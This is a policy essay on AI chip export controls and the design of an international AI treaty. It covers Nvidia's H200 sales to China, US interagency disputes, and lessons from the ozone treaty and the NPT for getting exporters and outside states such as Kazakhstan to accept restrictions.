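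The H200 had a similar start. According to a congressional report, by 11 May 2026 BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell (WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026). Two months later, the head of BIS told Congress there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026).

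Chinese companies seem to want Nvidia's H200 chip, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke in November of a "paucity of orders" for it, The Straits Times reported. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, while Beijing was holding back the 600,000 in Hong Kong to reduce China's dependence on American technology.

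The payments to the US government set a bad precedent for a treaty, because a government that earns money from each exception has a reason to allow more of them. If customs officers valued the chips at their sale price, the tariff on $2.4 billion of sales would be $600 million. Nvidia reports that it could not pass any of the tariff on to its customers, so the tariff did not discourage them from buying. An AI agreement should forbid exporting states from taking a share of the revenue from sales they exempt.

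### Who decides in Washington

The Commerce Department writes the chip rules, but other departments have a say. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed Commerce for delaying action against Megaspeed. He said the Treasury, State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted restrictions on the company for months, but that Commerce "has the pen" (The Korea Times, *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*, 2026). *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) cites sources who say that Trump approved curbs three times while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick stalled.

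Officials described the policy inconsistently. Bessent said Trump had made clear that China should receive no Nvidia chips above the H100, but BIS had been licensing the stronger H200 since January. A week later Bessent played down the disagreement with Lutnick and said "the proper chip restrictions are in place".

Licensing sales one at a time also exposes individual decisions to pressure. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. Nvidia says the process took more than half a year and imposed strict conditions. Both accounts could be true of different applications, but outsiders cannot judge because they do not see the applications or the reasons for each decision.

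Nvidia has also lobbied in public. In January 2025 it called the Diffusion Rule "unprecedented and misguided", according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025), and four months later the new administration abandoned the rule. But when Nvidia asked to sell China its more advanced Blackwell chips, it did not get permission, according to Mathur's *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (2026).

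BIS issued its rule on remote access within days of Huang's resignation on 12 November 2026. The resignation may not have prompted the rule, because Caputo and Curi had reported Trump's approval of curbs the day before he resigned. Nvidia's board has since set up an export control committee, to which the company's trade compliance team will report (Bonifacic, 2026, *NVIDIA Establishes Export Control Committee Following Jensen Huang Resignation*). Huang's successor will face the same commercial incentive to sell to China.

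### Whether lost sales build up foreign rivals

Huang mainly argued that controls strengthen Nvidia's Chinese competitors. In an interview quoted in Business Today's *Nvidia's China dilemma*, he called the policy a mistake that would be "hard to unwind". He reasoned that Chinese buyers who cannot get Nvidia's chips buy Huawei's instead. Huawei would spend the money on better chips, and programmers would write their software to run on them. Eventually Huawei would sell the chips and software together in other countries, and Nvidia would lose its place as the standard.

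Chinese companies are supplying a growing share of the chips that China obtains, and Beijing kept out H200s that Washington was willing to let Nvidia sell. Chinese experts quoted in *Nvidia CEO's exit highlights mounting politicization of US tech* (Zhang, 2026) predict that tighter controls will encourage innovation in China. The article appeared in Chinese state media, which have an interest in discouraging controls.

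The H200 case suggests that selling more chips no longer guarantees Nvidia a place in the Chinese market, which weakens the argument for relaxing the controls now. But Beijing may have adopted this policy because of the earlier controls, which would fit Huang's argument. China was subsidizing its chip industry long before 2022, so nobody can say how much of the change the controls caused.

The argument about research money is weaker. Shortages of factory capacity and memory limit Huawei's output, and extra revenue cannot fix them quickly. Nvidia has not had to cut its research either. In the July 2026 quarter it spent $7.1 billion on research and development, 64 percent more than a year earlier, and $19.7 billion on share buybacks. ASML is less able to absorb lost sales, since its sales to China in 2024 were more than twice the roughly €4.3 billion it spent on research that year.

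Losing the software standard is a more serious long-term risk. In its July filing, Nvidia warned investors that demand for its products could fall if popular open-source models ran mainly on competitors' platforms. Chinese developers publish many of the best open models, so they could make Huawei's chips attractive abroad by designing their models to run on them. Huawei cannot currently supply even its home market, but the risk will grow if Chinese factories expand by 2030 as much as some forecasts suggest.

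A treaty restriction that ends when a state joins would threaten the exporter's software standard less than an open-ended national control, because programmers in the restricted state would have less reason to abandon software they might soon be able to use freely again.

### Why CFC producers came to accept a treaty

DuPont, the largest CFC producer, made about a quarter of the world's supply in the 1980s, but CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue. American producers at first fought regulation. The United States had already banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and the producers feared it would impose further limits while European companies kept selling. In 1986 their industry group endorsed international limits.

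A uniform rule also created a market for substitutes. These cost more to make than CFCs, so few customers would have switched voluntarily. Once every country had to phase out CFCs, companies with the expertise to make the replacements could sell them at higher prices. The limits on output raised the price of CFCs, so producers could earn more per tonne while they prepared to switch. DuPont did not promise to stop making CFCs until March 1988, after governments had signed the treaty and the scientific evidence had strengthened. The prospect of profit made its decision easier but was probably not the only reason for it.

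A ban on selling chips to outside states removes buyers and leaves more chips for everyone else, whereas limits on CFC output raised prices by making the product scarcer. The ban costs exporters little while demand exceeds supply, but it would push prices down in a weak market.

The closest equivalent to a CFC substitute is a chip with built-in safeguards, such as location checks or a requirement for regular approval. If members allowed outside states to buy only these chips, manufacturers could sell to customers they would otherwise lose. If members also required these chips in their own large data centres, they would create demand for replacements, as the phase-out of CFCs did. Every manufacturer would bear the extra cost, but those that built reliable safeguards first would gain.

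Buyers may not trust chips with such safeguards. In July 2025, after American lawmakers proposed requiring location checks on chips, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Inspectors from a treaty body could examine the design and confirm what the safeguards do, which might reassure buyers more than a promise from Nvidia or the US government.

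A cap on training could cost Nvidia much more than the trade clause. Most of its revenue comes from customers in likely member states. If a cap reduced its sales outside China by 10 percent, Nvidia would lose about $11 billion a quarter, nearly five times its licensed sales to China. It also reports $99 billion of investments in other companies, including AI developers, and has agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of payments connected with data centres for OpenAI. Drafters should expect chip companies to oppose the limits on AI even if they accept the ban on sales to outsiders.

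### Keeping exporting states in line

**Equal rules for all exporters.** A company will object less to losing a customer if its competitors cannot take the order. The US applies the same conditions to Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable chip. A treaty would extend this equal treatment across borders, and a company that broke the rules could lose access to members' markets. In 1987 the US Senate voted to bar Toshiba from selling in the United States for at least two years after a subsidiary sold advanced equipment to the Soviet Union. According to Observer, Toshiba's chairman and president resigned within hours.

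Equal rules cost governments little, but they require all exporters to give up sales, including sales that would do no harm. Some exporters would also still lose more than others. A full ban on sales to China would take away a small part of Nvidia's revenue and perhaps a third of ASML's, so the Dutch government would face stronger pressure than the US government to leave the agreement.

**Purchase commitments.** Members can promise to buy what an exporter would have sold to outsiders. Nvidia has already committed to $390 billion of purchases from its suppliers, and the latest increase is mainly multi-year memory contracts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Such contracts make a memory maker much less dependent on Chinese customers. But Nvidia can cancel or reschedule some of its orders, so the contracts offer less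 protection in a slump.

Member governments could guarantee a minimum level of sales for companies such as ASML. Replacing half of ASML's 2024 sales to China would cost up to €5 billion a year, though members would pay only if other customers did not buy the machines. But someone would have to use the machines that governments bought, and the extra machines would eventually produce extra chips, which could work against an agreement meant to limit AI. Members could avoid this by paying for maintenance or research instead of new machines.

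**Burden-sharing.** Exporting states with small losses could compensate those with large ones. In the invented example below, the states share the total loss so that each loses the same proportion of its sales.

| Exporting state | Yearly sales before the ban | Sales lost | Loss before sharing | Payment | Loss after sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $400 billion | $8 billion | 2% | Pays $12 billion | 5% |
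| B | $30 billion | $10 billion | 33% | Receives $8.5 billion | 5% |
| C | $70 billion | $7 billion | 10% | Receives $3.5 billion | 5% |

State A pays the others more than it loses in sales, and its parliament might refuse to approve the payments. In practice, members would probably share only part of the losses, and they should count lost profits rather than lost revenue.

Measuring the losses is also difficult, because nobody knows what companies would have sold without the ban. If members had based compensation on licence applications, Nvidia and AMD could have claimed for 3.4 million chips, although Beijing was letting in very few. Past sales are a better measure, but the choice of year matters. ASML sold about €2.9 billion of equipment and services to China in 2022 and €10.2 billion in 2024. Average sales over several years before negotiations begin would be harder to manipulate. The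 payments should also shrink each year to encourage companies to find other customers.

Instead of granting case-by-case waivers, members could review the list of controlled chips once a year, on a fixed date, using published evidence. Any change would apply to every exporter, and no government could grant waivers between reviews. Case-by-case waivers give companies a reason to lobby all year and make planning harder. Nvidia took a further $0.4 billion charge on H200s it could not sell, bringing its charges on the two chips to $4.9 billion. That is about twice its licensed Hopper sales to China in the October quarter.

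The drawbacks are that a harmless sale might have to wait a year and that companies would concentrate their lobbying on the weeks before each review. Buyers would stockpile if they knew a tighter rule was coming, so members should apply tighter rules at once and give notice only of looser ones. Exporters would then be left with chips made for customers they could no longer supply, as Nvidia was in 2025. Members could agree in advance to buy those chips at cost, which would remove one of the exporters' fairest complaints without compensating them for lost future sales.

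## Judging whether restrictions attract or deter outside states

Supporters of a trade restriction predict that outside governments will join the agreement rather than lose access to chips. Critics predict that these governments will see the restriction as containment in the Cold War sense, meant to hold back a rival state rather than to keep dangerous AI away from places without inspectors. They expect the governments to respond by building their own supply or forming a rival group.

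| What to watch | If restrictions attract states | If restrictions deter states |
|---|---|---|
| Who joins, and when | Buyers with no other supplier join soon after the ban | Only close allies join |
| Spending on domestic chips | Changes little, or falls once a state joins | Rises after the ban, even where imports would be cheaper |
| Response to limited offers | States accept inspections to get chips | States turn down chips they could buy |
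| Rival organizations | Lose members | Gain members and start supplying the restricted goods |

A state may respond to restrictions by building its own supply and still join the agreement later. When the United States became an unreliable supplier of reactor fuel in the 1970s, Brazil's military government bought nuclear technology from West Germany and secretly learned to enrich uranium, which it announced in 1987. In 1998 Brazil joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which it had criticized for decades as discriminatory. By then it had returned to civilian rule and begun mutual inspections with Argentina, so supply restrictions were only part of the reason. Still, in 1987 the restrictions would have looked like a failure. The US chip controls are only four years old, so it may be too early to judge them.

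No AI case tests the supporters' prediction directly, because no chip restriction yet ends when a state joins an agreement.

### China before and after the 2022 controls

China wanted its own chip industry long before the US export controls of October 2022. Its "Made in China 2025" plan, published in 2015, aimed for 70 percent self-sufficiency in core components and materials within ten years. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds*, a student prize essay, dates the national goal of self-sufficiency in advanced manufacturing to 2020 and argues that the US controls then strengthened Chinese officials' belief that they should not rely on any other power.

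China's state funding for chips fits that account. The country's main state chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The second round was 47 percent larger than the first, and the third was 69 percent larger than the second, so the controls may have sped up an existing policy. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Washington had already put Huawei on a trade blacklist in May 2019.

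China's decision to restrict imports of H200 chips that the US was willing to sell is stronger evidence for the critics. A government that only wanted the most computing power would have let them in. However, the US controls never offered China access in return for limits on AI, so China's reaction to them doesn't show how it would respond to a treaty that did.

Chinese officials have objected to US-led groups in general terms. On 16 November 2026, the day after ten states signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting AI supply chains, a reporter asked foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning about it. She said that China opposed dividing countries along ideological lines or forming closed, exclusive groups, VOA reports. She called such groups "small circles" in the Chinese wording quoted in etnet's *【ＡＩ】美與9國構建AI供應鏈安全框架* (2026). She also said that Beijing and Washington were still in contact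 about the meeting between Trump and Xi, which took place that week.

Li Yong of the China Society for WTO Studies goes further, accusing Washington of "geopolitical containment" and of wanting to split the global market in two, according to *US AI take-sides push risks tech split, seen as futile gamble* (Qi and Yin, 2026), an article in Chinese state media. Such statements are easy to make, and Beijing would probably object to any technology group led by the United States, so its spending and its refusal of H200s are better guides to what it will do.

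### The draft letter to 35 countries

In August 2026 Reuters reported that the US State Department had drafted a letter that would tell partner governments to choose between the American and Chinese AI groups. The letter was addressed to the 35 signatories of a US "AI Opportunity Statement" from June. The draft does not name China, but it says that countries cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own", according to the Reuters report, which CNA carried as *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*.

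The draft was undated, and Reuters could not determine when the US planned to send it. The State Department declined to comment. China's embassy in Washington replied that such actions "will only stifle global AI advances", according to Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China*.

The choice was most pressing for Kazakhstan, the only state known to belong to both groups. It joined Pax Silica on 25 June and China's organization three weeks later. Qazinform's *Kazakhstan joins U.S.-led Pax Silica initiative* reports that the country's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, had said working with the American group would bring investment and technology transfer. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* quotes President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev as saying in Shanghai that no country "should remain only a consumer of artificial intelligence".

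Kazakh officials did not comment publicly on the conflict between the two memberships in the weeks after the Reuters report. Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026) reports that the Kazakh and Chinese academies of sciences agreed on 18 August to develop an AI platform for research together, and treats this as a sign that Kazakhstan would not give way. The sign is weak, because the agreement came only four days after the Reuters report and the academies had probably been preparing it for longer. A late November editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, is stronger evidence, since it still described Kazakhstan as belonging to both groups.

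Uzbekistan, which belongs to China's organization and wants closer cooperation with the United States, was more open. Bobur Khodjaev, an aide to its president, said that American companies offered the most advanced chips and models, that China offered much cheaper open ones, and that Uzbekistan "would like to have access to both."

Zamir Karazhanov, a Kazakh political scientist, expects US pressure on his country to fail. He says in the Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Navigates Rival U.S. and China AI Frameworks* (2026) that Kazakhstan is probably closer to the Chinese approach, because it wants equal access to technology and does not want AI to become a political tool.

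Kazakhstan also has bargaining power, because a major uranium supplier can hurt the states that exclude it. It mined about 40 percent of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28 percent of the uranium delivered to US civilian reactor operators, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026).

The episode is a poor test of a chip ban. The benefit at risk was a share in joint investment projects, and nobody is known to have received the draft letter. A treaty clause would withhold AI chips, which are more valuable, from states that don't accept limits on AI. Under the draft letter, countries would have had to promise loyalty, which is harder than accepting such limits for a country that borders China. An AI agreement should therefore let its parties belong to other AI organizations, as long as they keep their obligations on training and exports.

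### China's own organization

The 29 founders of the Shanghai-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) signed its agreement on 16 July 2026. Ten are African, 12 are Asian, and the others include Russia, Brazil and Serbia, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Another eight states signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records these signatures but gives no reasons for them.

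WAICO's aims are broad. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists international cooperation, global governance, and AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". These aims include neither a cap on training nor a promise of chips. Alongside the organization, China has promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars over five years. Even if all of them went to the other 36 members, each would get about 28 places a year.

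Xi has also promoted Chinese open-weight models as an alternative for countries that cannot afford or easily obtain the leading closed ones. That offer is worth much more than the courses if China's planned export controls do not restrict open releases.

WAICO resembles the rival group that critics predict, though its timing only partly supports them. China proposed the organization in July 2025, almost three years after the first US chip controls but five months before Pax Silica began. China may have been responding to the controls or to American leadership in AI generally, or pursuing its long-standing wish for a larger role in setting global rules.

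WAICO also does not yet supply the advanced chips that a ban would withhold. China is short of them itself, so members can get Chinese models but would still need hardware from elsewhere to run them for large numbers of people. If Chinese chip output grows as much by 2030 as some forecasts suggest, China could sell chips through WAICO. Such sales would fit the critics' prediction far better than the signatures do.

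### What other governments have done

Many of the governments in Pax Silica and WAICO deal with both the United States and China outside the two groups, although the membership lists look like two blocs. Pax Silica has 26 signatories and WAICO has 37, and RUSI reported in October that Kazakhstan was the only state in both.

Seven Southeast Asian states have signed the WAICO agreement, including Malaysia and Indonesia, which Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries* lists as founders. Malaysia has since promised to comply with US chip rules and is preparing a disclosure law for data centres. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration, but within days its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, was promoting AI cooperation with China in healthcare and manufacturing, according to The Standard. Australia, which also signed the declaration, agreed to talks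 with China on AI safety.

To obtain American chips, the Gulf companies G42 and Humain accepted limits on buying from Chinese suppliers. The UAE and Qatar have signed the San Francisco Declaration, while Oman is a founder of WAICO.

**India** also signed the San Francisco Declaration and has not joined WAICO. Pax Silica includes no threat to cut off states that stay out, so neither decision was a response to a chip ban.

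In *Brazil Joins China-Led AI Body WAICO as US Stays Out*, the Rio Times interprets Brazil's membership in WAICO as a hedge, because the government is also working on an AI law similar to the European Union's. This is the newspaper's interpretation, not an official explanation.

Thirteen African states have signed the WAICO agreement, including South Africa, Kenya, Ethiopia, Sudan, Tanzania and Togo. Joining commits them to little and may bring them training and influence over the organization's first rules, so it is weak evidence of how they would react to a ban.

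The best evidence that restrictions can change behaviour comes from the Gulf and Malaysia. In both cases the United States controlled chips that the other side wanted, and it got specific concessions. None of the governments had to accept a limit on AI development, which would be a much larger concession. The Gulf companies also received permission to buy chips worth billions of dollars, so the size of the reward may explain their promises better than fear of a ban.

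Cooperation has not always brought better access. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November, and four days later a new US licence requirement for chips took effect there. The same requirement applies to Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil, which had joined China's group in July. Pax Silica contains no firm promise of chips, so Washington broke no commitment. But an outside government would have little reason to think that signing protects its chip supply.

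### The complaint about two classes of states

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other party must forgo nuclear weapons, while the five only promise to negotiate towards disarmament. India, which never joined, has long called the treaty discriminatory. An agreement that reserved advanced chips for its members would invite the same complaint, especially if the founders kept much more computing capacity than later members could build.

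Some people outside the main AI powers already object to the chip controls on these grounds. Kazakhstan needs special permission to buy certain chips. Madina Abdrakhmanova of the country's Institute of Smart Systems and Artificial Intelligence contrasted this with Elon Musk's freedom to buy 100,000 graphics cards, according to The Astana Times' *AI Could Enhance Kazakhstan’s Global Competitiveness, Yet Challenges Remain*.

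Because Belfield modelled his plan on the NPT, the complaint applies directly to it. He replies that a conditional route to advanced chips is better for China than none. He also proposes that the new AI agency both monitor compliance and promote research, access and shared benefits, much as the IAEA promotes civilian nuclear power.

The reply is convincing for states that already face a ban, but much less so for states that can buy chips freely today. In the example below, full access to members' chips is worth 100 points, and a member loses 30 points from the agreement's limits and inspections. China can meet 39 percent of its needs from outside suppliers and smuggling, as in the earlier estimate for 2026. A second state can buy everything it wants now, but could obtain only 15 percent of that once members stopped selling to it.

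| State | Position today | If it stays outside | If it joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 39 | 39 | 70 |
| State that buys chips freely today | 100 | 15 | 70 |

Both states should join. China ends up 31 points better off than today. The other state gains 55 points by joining rather than staying out, so its incentive is stronger, but it still ends up 30 points worse off than today. Its government could reasonably object that members took something away and then made joining a condition of getting it back. To leave that state no worse off, members would have to provide other benefits worth at least 30 points, such as loans, technical help or protection from dangerous AI. The protection counts only if the government believes the danger is real.

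Unequal treatment does not always keep states out. Only India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined the NPT, although North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. But most parties agreed not to build weapons they had no firm plans for, and many gained security from knowing their neighbours had agreed to the same. Far more governments want advanced AI than wanted nuclear weapons, so an unequal AI agreement would probably meet more resistance.

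Outside states have much less reason to complain that the restrictions are meant to hold them back if members also limit themselves. Suppose a leading member's largest training run is ten times the size of an outside state's. If both increase their runs 2.5-fold a year, the gap stays at ten to one. If the member stops at an agreed cap and the outside state joins, gets chips and keeps increasing its runs at that rate, it catches up in about two and a half years. A government that only wanted to hold a rival back would have no reason to accept such a cap.

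A training cap would still leave some inequality, because the United States has most of the world's AI chips and its companies could keep using them to run models for customers. Members would also need to admit the same inspectors as everyone else. Otherwise, outside states would have to trust members to obey the cap.

### Choices that make joining easier

**Help with compliance** has the best historical support. China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol at first and wanted financial help before joining. In 1990 the parties agreed to create a fund for developing countries, with $160 million for its first three years and up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The treaty's trade bans were taking effect over the same period, so the fund alone may not have persuaded them. For AI, some help would cost very little, such as the list of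 chip importers that Malaysia requested.

**Published criteria** have worked against money laundering. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, lists countries with weak controls and agrees a plan with each. It removes a country after assessors confirm on site that it has carried out the plan. The UAE was on the list from March 2022 to February 2024. Members of the task force can be listed too, and Turkey was for almost three years. Listing works partly because banks become wary of listed countries. But a country can pass new laws without enforcing them well, so an AI agreement could copy the plans and site visits, and count chips instead of laws.

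**Open accession** means that any state willing to accept the duties can join. China describes WAICO this way, and *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Foreign Minister Wang Yi welcomed all parties before its launch. The eight additional signatures within about two weeks suggest that open membership helps a group grow quickly when the duties are light. They are weaker evidence that it would do the same for an agreement with inspections. The NPT shows more clearly that heavy duties can keep states out, since India could join only by giving up its nuclear weapons and has stayed outside.

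**Equal limits** applied to members and newcomers under the ozone treaty, although developing countries had ten extra years to comply. Every UN member state eventually joined, but the treaty also offered money, affordable substitutes and continued trade, so nobody can isolate the effect of equal treatment. A similar delay would be risky in an AI agreement, because a state with enough chips could train a dangerous model during those years. Members could instead give poorer states more time for paperwork and registration but apply the training cap from the first day.

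**Advance notice** gives a willing government time to change its laws before restrictions start. Countries signed the ozone treaty in September 1987, more than two years before its first import ban began. The US remote-access rule, by contrast, gave data centres 90 days to obtain licences for large Chinese customers they already served.

Long notice also encourages buyers to stockpile, as Chinese companies did with high-bandwidth memory. Members could give a year's notice but limit each country's purchases during that year to what it bought the year before. In the earlier example of a state with 100,000 H100-equivalents, about 61,000 were less than a year old, so the state could buy another 61,000. Without the limit, it would buy more than 150,000 if its purchases grew 2.5-fold. Under a low cap on training, even 61,000 chips would be far too many, and members would have to make sales during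 the notice period conditional on inspections.

**Narrow bans** have the least direct evidence behind them. Khodjaev's remarks suggest that developing countries care greatly about affordable tools for ordinary work, which a broad ban would take away. TSMC's reported delays to orders for phone and car chips illustrate how far a control can spread beyond AI training. A ban that spared such products would probably cause less resentment, but no government has yet cited a narrow ban as its reason for joining an agreement. Narrow bans also leave outsiders with less to gain from joining. Members can reduce this trade-off between resentment and incentive by exempting small purchases and ordinary chips while withholding the large clusters that governments want for national AI projects.
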